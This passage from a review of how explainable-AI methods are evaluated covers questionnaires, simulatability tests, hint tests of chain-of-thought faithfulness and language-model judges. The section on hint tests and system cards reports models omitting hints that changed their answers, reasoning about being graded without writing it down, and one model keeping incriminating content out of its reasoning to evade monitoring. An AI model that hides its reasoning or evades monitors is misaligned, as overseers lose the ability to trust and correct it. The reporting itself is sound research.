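Even this result may be too favourable to explanations. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poor randomisation or selective reporting, and compared explanations with predictions alone at each level of risk.

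| Risk of bias | Effect of explanations | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | No |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | Yes |
| High | 0.28 | Yes |

The effect is larger in lower-quality studies, so the best evidence is compatible with no average benefit. Attributions, counterfactuals and examples did not differ significantly in their effects. Haag measures the share of correct decisions, which rises when users simply agree more often with a model that is more accurate than they are. Even a solid effect would therefore not prove that explanations help people catch errors.

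The most recent meta-analysis, from October 2026, seems more favourable. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 on the same scale as Haag's. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35.

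Vaccaro and colleagues report that the gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation. This does not contradict Haag, because Vaccaro and colleagues compare against people who had no AI. They warn that this part of their analysis is exploratory and cannot establish causes, and the experiments with explanations may also have used better models or easier tasks. Haag provides better evidence of what an explanation adds to a prediction, although it covers far fewer papers.

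### When explanations have helped

An average near zero can hide cases where explanations work. Several experiments suggest that explanations help most when people can use them to confirm or reject the answer, as Mishra and colleagues argue, drawing on earlier work by Fok and Weld. Mishra and colleagues' own explanations described how the model had reached its advice but added no evidence about the car. At the bank, an officer can check the explanation "late payments in the credit file" by opening the file, but has nothing to check if the explanation says only that this feature contributed 0.25 to the score.

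The ease of checking answers may explain why Cohen and colleagues got a different result when they replaced the puzzles with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They gave 80 people answers from a model that was right on 60% of the questions.

| Support | Correct answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
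| With the AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

With the language model's explanations, participants followed correct answers more often and corrected wrong ones more often, so they got better at telling the two apart. They outperformed the model only with this form of support. A plausible reason is that readers can compare a verbal argument with the text of the question step by step, which is harder when the explanation puts a visual pattern into words. However, Cohen and colleagues did not vary how easy the explanations were to check. Each group had 20 people, and the paper gives identical test statistics for accuracy and for the correction of errors, which suggests a copying mistake in one of them. The difference in accuracy is still large enough to take seriously.

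Expertise makes checking easier too. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues tested heat maps on domain experts doing real tasks from their work. In a manufacturing task, experts who saw heat maps had a median error rate one-fifth that of experts who saw only the predictions. Such experts can compare the highlighted area with what they know about the product. Most of the studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed tested people without this expertise.

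People weigh the effort of checking advice against what is at stake. Raees and Papangelis cite findings that people are less likely to accept wrong advice when a right answer is worth much more to them than the trouble of checking. An experiment with trivial stakes may therefore underestimate how useful an explanation would be at work. An experiment may also overestimate this if a busy officer has less time per case than a paid participant.

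An explanation also needs to contain something the user does not already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two earlier experiments by estimating how much information about the right answer the explanations added to people's own judgement. When people tried to spot deceptive texts, all three types of explanation improved their decisions. When they judged whether a text was positive or negative, the explanations added almost nothing to what they could see for themselves and hardly helped. The paper recommends running a pilot without explanations, so that researchers can choose explanations that supply the information people lack.

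Explanations can help users before they look at any particular prediction. In the experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, domain experts could do each task themselves or delegate it to an AI. Those who were first given an explanation of the AI's overall logic judged their own ability more accurately and delegated more often and more effectively. Explanations might similarly help a bank that lets its officers choose which applications to leave to the model, even if they never help an officer catch an individual error.

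Feedback may also matter. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed 74 studies and found that combining explanations with feedback on results was promising for teams that aim to outperform both the person and the AI alone. Officers who learn which of their decisions turned out badly can work out which explanations tend to accompany the model's errors. The participants in Mishra and colleagues' study never learned whether they had been right, so they could not discover that agreement between the verdicts meant nothing.

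## User satisfaction, understanding and plausibility

After reading an explanation, a loan officer may feel that she understands the model, may be able to predict what it will do, and may make better decisions with it. Any of these can happen without the others, but many studies measure only the feeling of understanding. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) propose, as a hypothesis to test, that a satisfying explanation helps users form a good mental model of the system, which then leads to appropriate trust and better performance. Later experiments cast doubt on both steps.

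### What the questionnaires measure

User studies are often informal. *An Overview of Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (Xai)* (2024) cites a review that found that 59% of papers reported only an informal user study, while 9% reported a thorough evaluation with well-defined measures. A standard questionnaire at least makes results easier to compare. Two common ones are the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, by Hoffman and colleagues, and the System Causability Scale, which Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2019) introduced in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*. "Causability" is their word for how well an explanation gives a user causal understanding in a particular setting. On both scales, users rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

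| | Explanation Satisfaction Scale | System Causability Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Following the explanation | I understand it; it is satisfying, detailed enough and complete | I understood it, and needed no help; it was consistent; it helped me understand causes; most people would soon learn to follow it |
| Using it | It tells me how to use the system, serves my goals, shows how accurate the system is and lets me judge when to trust it | It fitted what I know; I could change the level of detail; I needed no further references; it came in good time |
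| The data | (none) | The data included all relevant causal factors |
| Score | Sum of 8 ratings, from 8 to 40 | Sum of 10 ratings divided by 50, from 0.2 to 1 |

Hoffman and colleagues developed their scale by asking 35 people at a research meeting whether each of nine draft statements was essential, useful or unnecessary. They dropped one that many found confusing. The ratings of the statements rise and fall together (Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of this, is 0.86), but that does not show what they measure. Eight volunteers then rated good explanations and deliberately bad ones. The good ones averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The volunteers probably used the nine-statement draft, since 42.75 is above the final scale's maximum of 40. The bad explanations contained errors and irrelevant details, so they were easier to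 spot than a neat explanation that is wrong about the model.

There is less evidence for the System Causability Scale. Holzinger and colleagues illustrate it with one doctor, who gave a heart disease risk calculator 43 points out of 50, or 0.86. *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024) reports that the scale was validated only in one small medical pilot study, and *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) notes that the scale's design puts brevity before validity. *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users* (2025) describes an Italian version. Experts who reviewed its statements rejected the one about how quickly most people would learn to understand the explanations, and three others needed rewording.

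Scores on the causability scale are also easy to misread. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) treats 0.68 as average, which matches the norm of 68 out of 100 for the System Usability Scale, the older questionnaire that Holzinger and colleagues used as their model. But the usability scale starts at 0, so neutral answers throughout give 50 out of 100 on it and 0.60 on the causability scale. Ratings that give 68 on the usability scale would give 0.74 on the causability scale.

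On both explanation scales, agreement is always the favourable answer, so a participant who politely agrees with everything gets full marks. The usability scale mixes favourable and unfavourable statements, so the same participant would get 50 out of 100.

Even honest answers record only the user's opinion, so a loan officer could agree with every statement on either scale and still wrongly expect the bank to accept the applicant with all three marks once the debt is gone.

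### Tests of understanding

To find out whether people understand a model, researchers can ask them to predict its behaviour. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, use two forms of this test, and a third kind of test concerns faults:

- **Forward simulation:** participants study some examples, then predict the model's output for new inputs.
- **Counterfactual simulation:** participants see an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predict the output for an altered version of that input.
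- **Fault-finding:** participants try to work out what is wrong with a model or an explanation.

A user can have an accurate explanation and still predict the model's decisions wrongly. Suppose an officer has seen the Shapley values for the applicant with all three marks (0.25, 0.25 and 0.3) and has to predict what happens if the applicant clears the debt and the late payments at this bank. She subtracts the values for those two features from 0.9, gets 0.35 and expects the bank to accept. The model gives 0.6 and the bank refuses. If she uses the same subtraction for all eight possible applicants, she gets six decisions right. With the rule "refuse if either late-payment feature is 1", she would get all eight right.

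Hoffman and colleagues describe a fault-finding task in which participants look for mistakes that the researcher has built into an explanation. Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020), in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, propose showing people a model's wrong decisions and asking for the cause, such as a partly hidden object or a lack of similar training examples. The researchers first have to agree on the cause of each mistake. Planting the fault during training, like the made-up word in the text classifier described earlier, avoids this problem.

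Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one kind of task, because people who can draw a good diagram of a system do not always predict its behaviour well. They also suggest asking participants how confident they are in each prediction and why they made it, which helps to distinguish understanding from lucky guesses.

### How to run a simulatability test

Hase and Bansal's forward test has four steps:

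1. Participants study 16 examples with the correct answers and the model's outputs, but no explanations.
2. Without looking back, they predict the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They study the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predict the outputs for the same new inputs again.

The result is the change in accuracy between steps 2 and 4. In the counterfactual version, participants also predict twice, first without explanations of the original inputs and then with them.

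The explained examples have to differ from the test inputs because many explanations reveal the answer. LIME's explanations, for instance, included the model's predicted probability. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that had used the same examples for both.

Participants can also score well by knowing the subject instead of the model. If the bank's model is right about 90% of applicants, an officer who can tell who will repay predicts 90% of its outputs without knowing how it works. Hase and Bansal therefore chose equal numbers of cases that the model got right and wrong. In the counterfactual test, each alteration had an even chance of changing the output. They also required participants to answer for every input, because letting them skip some would favor a method that explains only a few cases clearly.

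They attribute any improvement to the explanations, but by step 4 participants have also studied the examples twice and seen the test inputs before. A control group that repeats every step without explanations would show how much of the improvement comes from practice. Davis and colleagues recommend such a group, with random assignment, as the standard for experiments on explanations. Some researchers replace the participants with language models, but these can bypass the explanations, according to the title of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026).

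### Whether satisfying explanations improve prediction

Hase and Bansal gave these tests to 32 students with some training in computing or statistics. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative and predicted who earns more than $50,000. Besides LIME, the students saw four kinds of explanation:

- Anchor gives a rule that nearly always fixes the model's output.
- The prototype method shows a similar typical case.
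- The decision boundary method shows, step by step, changes that would flip the output.
- The composite combines the other four kinds.

The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, first by type of data and then, for the same responses, by type of test. The last column gives the average rating, on a scale of 1 to 7, of whether the explanation showed why the system "thought what it did".

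| Method | Film reviews | Income data | Forward test | Counterfactual test | Rating (reviews, income) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 | 4.8, 5.4 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 | 3.9, 5.0 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** | 4.5, 4.2 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 | 3.9, 4.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 | 4.5, 5.1 |

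Only the two figures in bold are statistically significant, and with 20 comparisons, chance would produce about one significant result. The margins of error are around nine points, so the other methods may help too. In one failure, Anchor attributed a positive prediction to the word "bittersweet", and the students then had to predict the output for a version with "teary" in its place. The rule covered only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it gave them no information about the new version.

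The composite was among the best-rated methods but barely improved users' predictions on the income data. Across all methods, a one-point higher rating was associated with a change in the chance of a correct prediction of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for incomes. The experiment was therefore too small to tell whether ratings are useless or moderately useful as a guide to understanding.

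In a larger experiment, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (*Beyond Satisfaction*, December 2025) compared useful explanations with empty ones. They asked 189 people to choose the best age for hypothetical Americans to claim their state pension, and used an online calculator to determine the right answers. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the right answers. One group got no explanations. Another got useful ones, for example that people likely to live long should claim later to get larger monthly payments. A third got empty ones, for example that claiming at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. All three groups then did ten new cases without help, so this was a forward simulation test with a proper control group.

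| Explanations during practice | Average error in the test, in years |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 |
| Empty | 3.05 |
| Useful | 2.52 |

People who saw useful explanations did significantly better than those who saw empty ones, but the two groups were equally satisfied with the assistant, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. The advantage over people who saw no explanations was less certain. It was significant for the bonuses people earned but not for their average error.

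In the pension study, people who saw empty explanations were no more satisfied with the practice section than people who saw none. This does not support the same group's earlier claim, in the chess study, that almost any explanation raises satisfaction. People who were more satisfied with the practice tended to make smaller errors in the test (a correlation of −0.39), perhaps because participants answered the questionnaire after the test and knew how they had done. In both studies the researchers wrote the explanations themselves, so the results are more about questionnaires than about any explanation method.

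Users can also be more satisfied with one kind of explanation but perform better with another. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), users found rules the most satisfying and the easiest to understand. Counterfactuals improved their performance on the task but got lower ratings for satisfaction and simplicity.

### Whether understanding improves decisions

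In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested the second step of the hypothesis, from a good mental model to good decisions, in a series of experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model used either two or eight features, and its formula was either shown or hidden. Every version gave the same predictions for the ordinary apartments in the test, so only the presentation differed.

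In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula best predicted the model's output. But their own price estimates were no closer to the model's than those of people who saw the eight-feature model without its formula. The model was more accurate than they were, so following it more closely would have improved their estimates.

The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not, and a second experiment with lower prices gave the same result. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the odd layout. When they added a note pointing out unusual apartments, the difference between the groups almost disappeared, which supports their suspicion.

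*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* describes a more direct comparison. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues showed people photographs of meals and a simulated AI's judgement of whether the fat content was above a certain level. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations were either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In another, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, 65 of whom saw both kinds of explanation.

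| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Predicting the AI: accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Judging the meals: share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Judging the meals: accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Judging the meals: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preference reversed when the task changed, and those who judged the meals preferred the explanations that made them worse at catching the AI's errors. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that predicting the AI requires people to study the explanation, while those making a decision can skip it and accept the advice. When they asked 11 others to think aloud while judging meals, eight preferred explanations that showed similar meals, as in the prediction task. Thinking aloud may have made them pay more attention, so researchers who use this common technique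 may be changing the behavior they want to observe.

The experiment is good evidence against relying on preferences, and the researchers repeated both parts with the same main results. It is weaker evidence against simulatability tests, because its prediction task lacked Hase and Bansal's safeguards. Participants saw the true fat content, so they could have scored 75% by repeating the true answer every time, but they scored 64%.

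### Plausible explanations of sound and flawed models

Researchers measure plausibility, or how convincing an explanation looks, by collecting ratings or by comparing the explanation with what people have marked as important. Dembinsky and colleagues distinguish four combinations of model and explanation, which the table illustrates with a photograph that the model correctly labels as a bird. A heat map looks right if it highlights the bird and wrong if it highlights the branches behind it.

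| Heat map | Model | Explanation | What happens if the viewer goes by looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks right | Sound: uses the bird | True | The viewer rightly accepts both |
| Looks right | Flawed: uses the branches | False | The viewer trusts a model that will fail on birds in flight |
| Looks wrong | Flawed: uses the branches | True | The viewer may reject the explanation that exposed the fault |
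| Looks wrong | Sound: uses the bird | False | The viewer may reject a good model |

The viewer sees only the map and the prediction, which are the same in the first two rows and the same in the last two. Looking harder or asking more people therefore does not help tell the rows in each pair apart. An ornithologist knows where the bird is but not which pixels the model used. Finding that out requires testing the model, for example by covering the branches and checking whether the prediction changes.

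The table simplifies real cases. A false explanation of a sound model can also look right, for instance if it highlights the bird's wing when the model uses the beak. Plausibility also depends on the viewer. Dembinsky and colleagues cite findings that ratings of the same explanation vary with the task and the rater's cultural background. They also warn that developers who judge their own system tend to see what they expect.

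### When satisfaction is the right target

Subjective measures still have some value. People are unlikely to use an explanation they cannot follow, however accurate it is. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study of 100 people in which longer explanations slowed participants down and left them less satisfied. Despite their criticism, Buçinca and colleagues accept that preference and trust may predict whether users intend to pay attention to an AI.

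The user also has to judge some qualities of an explanation. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), people were most satisfied with counterfactuals they considered feasible and neither too simple nor too complex. For example, an applicant knows better than a computer whether they can earn £300 more, although the computer can check whether the extra income would change the bank's decision.

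Sometimes the user only wants reassurance. In their chess paper, Shymanski and colleagues give the example of a patient who wants to know that a prescription recommended by software treats their illness, but not how the drug works chemically. A short, almost empty explanation is enough, and testing whether the patient can predict the software's next recommendation would not show whether the explanation served its purpose. Shymanski and colleagues would still give detailed explanations to someone who has to make an important decision or supervise the system.

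Reassuring a patient helps them only if the prescription is right, and their satisfaction cannot establish that. Satisfaction is therefore most useful for choosing between explanations that have already passed a test of fidelity, such as two accurate ways of telling an applicant that both late-payment records must be clear.

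## Explanations written by language models

A language model can write a fluent explanation, true or false, of almost anything. How to test the explanation depends on what it describes.

| What the language model explains | Example | Fidelity test |
|---|---|---|
| Its own answer | A language model reads loan applications, recommends refusals and writes its reasons | Change the input or add a hint, and check whether the stated reasons reflect it |
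| Another model's output | A language model turns the Shapley values of a refused applicant into a letter | Draw predictions from the letter and run the scoring model to check them |
| An internal feature of a network | A language model describes what makes one part of a network respond | Use the description to predict when that part is active |

The model-level criteria apply to whichever model makes the decision. In the letter example, this is the bank's scoring formula, so a weak language model would make the letter worse without affecting the score. When a language model explains its own answer, writing the explanation can change the answer's accuracy. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* reports that four models solved an average of 25% of a set of school maths problems when they answered directly, and 81% when the prompt told them to reason step by step first. On a set of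 commonsense questions, accuracy was 76% either way. This written reasoning, known as chain of thought, comes before the answer and may help produce it, unlike a post-hoc explanation.

### Testing the reasons a model gives for its own answer

Suppose a language model recommends refusing an applicant and gives high debt as the reason. A researcher changes only the applicant's postcode, and the model now recommends approval. The postcode evidently affected the recommendation, so an accurate explanation would have mentioned it. The researcher can score the model's explanations by the share of answer-changing edits they mention. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so the researcher should also repeat the original prompt to see how often the answer changes without an edit.

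*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) asked models separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both questions, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument for each answer. The two arguments cannot both be right, and preliminary evidence suggests that the answers came from a bias towards yes or no. The rate of such contradictions was up to 13% for models in commercial use, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with written reasoning.

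A researcher can also edit the reasoning, by cutting it short or inserting a mistake, and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the model did not need that part of the text. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a study of models' internal activity in which the models settled on an answer early but kept writing reasoning. Such reasoning is unnecessary, but it can still be accurate, because a valid argument for an answer may match the process that produced it.

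### How often reasoning models mention a hint

In a hint test, the researcher knows in advance what the explanation should contain. The model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that an expert favours it. If the model switches to that option, the researcher checks whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint.

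Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes a test of this kind on two models from early 2025. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, or 29% of the runs that included a hint.

| Test | Model | Share of changed answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint |
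|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Young | Seed-1.6-Flash (lowest of 12) | 39.7% |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (highest of 12) | 89.9% |

A model's family and training method were better predictors than its size of how often it acknowledged hints. Models acknowledged fewer of the hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer (35.5%) than of those that appealed to someone's opinion (53.9%).

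These rates do not conflict with the 0.04% that Conmy found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because hint tests count only answers that a planted hint changed, while Conmy tested for contradictions on ordinary questions. Neither test measures what share of all a model's explanations are false.

The hint test can also underestimate fidelity. Suppose 100 answers switch to the hinted option, and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 60 of them. If 20 of the other 40 would have switched anyway, the hint caused only 80 switches, and the correct rate is 75% rather than 60%. This problem is worst when the hint points to the right answer, because a model may find that answer by itself on a second attempt. This may partly explain a result Young cites, in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

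Most users see the final answer but may never open the reasoning. Young searched both for keywords and found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* adds that a hint almost never appears in the answer alone. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in the answer. But answers are usually shorter, and a keyword search also counts reasoning that mentions a hint only to dismiss it. Still, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

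Developers' recent reports on newer models are mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 judges that the model's written reasoning reflects its later actions well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the models sometimes reason about being graded without writing it down. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol could and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI's findings come largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring, so they show what the model can do more than what it usually does.

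Incomplete reasoning can still be useful. Young cites Baker and colleagues' argument that a monitor needs reasoning that correlates with dangerous behaviour, not a full record of the computation. A bank that wants to catch its model using postcodes might be satisfied if postcodes appeared in the reasoning in half the cases, because it would discover the practice after a few applications. But an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused them needs a correct explanation of that decision.

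### Why two fidelity metrics disagreed on half the explanations

The two metrics in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* both test explanations that a model writes after giving its answer. One of them averages three scores:

- whether the explanation answers questions that the model itself writes from it
- whether the model's prediction changes when the model rewrites the explanation to support a different answer
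- whether the model recognises that it lacks information after the researcher removes the words it had called important.

The other metric uses only a rewritten explanation. The researcher has the original explanation edited as little as possible so that it supports a different answer, then gives the model the question and the edited version in a new session. If the model switches to the new answer, the original explanation counts as faithful.

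The 48% disagreement rate mentioned earlier is the average for four models on ECQA, a set of commonsense questions. The rate ranged from 36% for Mistral-7B to 54% for Llama-70B, and the average over six datasets was 50%. Neither metric was consistently stricter. On ECQA, more than twice as many explanations passed only the three-part metric as passed only the rewrite metric, but the pattern reversed on questions about cause and blame.

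The two metrics disagree partly because the three-part score was turned into a pass or fail. The cut-off was meant to pass the top quarter of explanations in each dataset. On ECQA, however, more than a quarter must have passed, because about a third of all explanations passed this metric and failed the other. Perhaps many explanations had the same score.

The metrics also have faults that a better cut-off would not fix, so an explanation that passes both may still be wrong about the model. A coherent explanation can contain the answers to questions about itself even if it is false, so the first of the three scores is not evidence of fidelity. The rewrite metric tests how readily a model follows an argument in its prompt. A model that accepted every argument would get a perfect score, whatever had produced its original answers.

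### Putting another model's explanation into words

Technical explanations are hard for lay people to read, but a language model can rewrite them. *Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) proposes this as the last of three layers. The first layer ensures fidelity to the model, and the second brings in human expertise.

Rewriting adds a second opportunity for error. A language model given the correct Shapley values for the applicant with all three marks might reasonably write "we refused you mainly because of your high debt", although debt never changes this bank's decisions. A reviewer who compared the letter with the Shapley values would find no mistake. Someone can catch it only by running the bank's model without the debt and seeing that it still refuses the applicant.

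*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) automates this check. Its system drafts an explanation from the output of several explanation methods, splits it into claims, and tests the doubtful ones by running the model being explained on edited inputs. It removes or rewrites claims that fail these tests, keeps those that pass, and leaves out or qualifies the rest.

Like other tests that remove one feature at a time, the check can fail when features duplicate each other. It could reject the explanation "late payments at this bank led to the refusal" because removing the record of those payments alone leaves the decision unchanged.

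To measure fidelity, Kim and colleagues built a benchmark of 41 scenarios from Crafter, an open-world survival game. They trained three game-playing models with different aims, one of which seeks diamonds, another hoards items, and another avoids attacking monsters. Each scenario combines a model, a situation in the game and a question, such as why the model made a pickaxe instead of a sword. The test has three steps:

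1. A language model reads the explanation and writes five predictions. Each one names a change to the situation and the action that the explanation implies the game-playing model will then take.
2. The researchers make each change and run the game-playing model.
3. The score is the share of predictions that match the model's actual actions.

A separate set of language-model ratings covers relevance and fluency. All the scores run from 0 to 1.

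| Source of the explanation | Fidelity | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard of explanation methods | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Language model with a structured workflow, no check | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| The same, with general reflection on the draft | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| The same, with claims tested on the model | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Asking the language model to reconsider its draft hardly helped, so the gain came from testing the claims. A score of 0.46 means that 46% of the predictions drawn from the explanations came true. The share of true statements in the explanations may differ, because one vague or misread statement can produce several wrong predictions. Guessing would not score 0.5, because the game offers many possible actions.

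The score is also a poor measure of how much of the model's behaviour an explanation covers. Each explanation gets its own predictions, so one that makes a few simple claims may face an easier test than one that describes a whole strategy. Kim and colleagues therefore advise reading the score together with a rating of how informative the explanation is, and using it only to compare methods under the same evaluator. Another reason for caution is that their system tests its claims by editing the situation and running the model, much as the benchmark does, which gives it an advantage similar to that of attribution methods designed around a particular fidelity measure. This advantage is less of a concern here, because the ability to predict the model's actions is useful in itself.

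### Descriptions of internal features

In research on the inside of neural networks, a feature is a pattern of internal activity, not a column of input data such as income. To explain a feature, a researcher can record how strongly it responds to many passages of text, then ask a language model to describe what the passages with the strongest responses have in common. A second language model, or a person, tests the description by using it to predict the feature's activity on new passages. The score can be the correlation between predicted and actual activity if the predictions are numbers, or the share of correct predictions if they are yes or no.

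The result depends heavily on which new passages the researcher chooses. Suppose a feature responds to "bank" as a place that lends money, but its description is just "the word bank". Of 100 new passages, 20 use "bank" for a lender, 10 use it for a river bank, and 70 don't contain the word. The description wrongly predicts activity for the 10 river banks. If the researcher tests it on the 20 active passages and a random 20 of the others, its accuracy will average about 94%, since few river banks will be in the sample. If the 20 others include all 10 river banks, accuracy falls to 75%. Testing only on active passages would give 100%, but so would the useless description "any text".

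Even a description that perfectly predicts a feature's activity covers only what activates the feature, not how the feature affects the network's output. The network may hardly use it. To test the effect, the researcher has to switch the feature off or strengthen it and check whether the output changes as expected. The bank would need this second test to find out whether a "postcode" feature affects a language model's recommendations.

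### What written explanations do to users' decisions

A written explanation can improve understanding without changing decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* describes work by Martens and colleagues, who had language models turn SHAP values and counterfactuals into short stories. General users found the stories more convincing than the originals in 93% of cases for SHAP and 90% for counterfactuals. Stories based on SHAP greatly improved users' objective understanding of the model but did not affect how often they agreed with it.

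The paper's own experiment, from May 2026, tested whether an explanation's style matters. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, predicted whether people earned more than a threshold amount or whether students would pass a course, and explained each prediction. The 320 participants saw the prediction either alone or with a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Each made 20 decisions and learned after every one whether it was right.

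The study tested the hypothesis, stated before data collection, that more persuasive explanations would increase reliance and reduce accuracy. The results supported neither part. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups, and neither did the match between people's confidence and their accuracy. Reliance was higher with explanations than with the prediction alone, but the difference was significant only for neutral explanations. Extremely persuasive explanations seemed to put some people off, and they slowed decisions.

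The rise in reliance on wrong predictions would explain why accuracy stayed the same. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o was here. If people follow both its right and its wrong predictions five percentage points more often, they gain 3.5 points of accuracy from the right ones and lose 1.5 from the wrong ones. To cancel the gain, reliance on wrong predictions has to rise more than twice as much as reliance on right ones. The researchers did not plan in advance to analyse right and wrong predictions separately, so the evidence for this rise is weaker than the evidence on accuracy. The study could also have missed a small improvement in accuracy.

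### Language models as judges and stand-in users

The persuasion experiment compared four conditions and required 320 people, each paid $5. Kim and colleagues compared six methods on 41 scenarios in three runs, which produced 738 explanations with five predictions each. Hiring people to write those predictions would have been slow and expensive, and a developer would have to hire them again after every change to the system. Young likewise used language models to classify thousands of reasoning texts.

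The saving is worthwhile only if the verdicts are reliable. Young cites a comparison of three automatic classifiers on the same 10,276 cases, in which the overall rate of acknowledged hints varied by 12.9 percentage points depending on the classifier. For hints that appealed to someone's opinion, agreement between two of the classifiers was as low as 0.06 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Percentage agreement can look high even when kappa is this low. Two judges who each answer yes at random 90% of the time will agree on 82% of cases, so if they actually agree on 83%, kappa is 0.06. A difference of a few points between models therefore means little if different judges assessed them.

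This comparison shows that the classifiers are inconsistent, but it doesn't show which of them a careful human reader would agree with. Kim and colleagues' check of their evaluator against two other language models has the same limit, because models trained on similar text may share mistakes. The persuasion experiment offers indirect evidence about people. Automated text analysis confirmed that the three styles differed in persuasive language, but people did not rely more on the extreme style, so a developer who used the text scores to predict their behaviour would have been wrong.

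High ratings from a language model can also hide low fidelity. In the game benchmark, the unchecked explanations got nearly perfect marks for relevance and fluency, although fewer than a fifth of the predictions drawn from them were correct. The judge had to rate only how well the text answered the question, so its marks did not measure fidelity. A safer design is to have the language model write the predictions and then check them against the explained model's behaviour, as the benchmark does for fidelity.

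A language model that stands in for a user can, like a human participant, score well by knowing the subject rather than understanding the model being explained. Kim and colleagues found this problem with familiar tables of data and chose game-playing models with unusual aims partly to prevent it. Even then, a language model cannot show whether a tired loan officer would read the explanation at all. Before relying on a stand-in, a developer can have people do the same task on a sample of cases and compare their results with the stand-in's for each type of case. The low agreement on opinion hints would be easy to miss in an overall average.

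## Choosing an explanation method for a given situation

No explanation method does best on every criterion, so the choice has to start from the situation in which someone needs an explanation. A practitioner can turn the criteria into a procedure with six steps:

1. State who is asking, what they want to know and what they will do with the answer.
2. Check that the model is good enough for that use.
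3. Keep only the methods that answer the question and run on the model.
4. Set minimum levels for the criteria that nobody should trade away, and drop every method that falls short of one.
5. Compare the remaining methods on the other criteria.
6. Test the finalists on users, alongside a control group that gets no explanation.

The steps that take little effort come early because a team that begins with a user study may find that it has compared two answers to the wrong question. The second step depends on the first because the purpose of an explanation affects whether a bad model is worth explaining. A developer looking for faults has good reason to explain a bad model, but a bank should not be using one to refuse people.

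### Matching a question to a method

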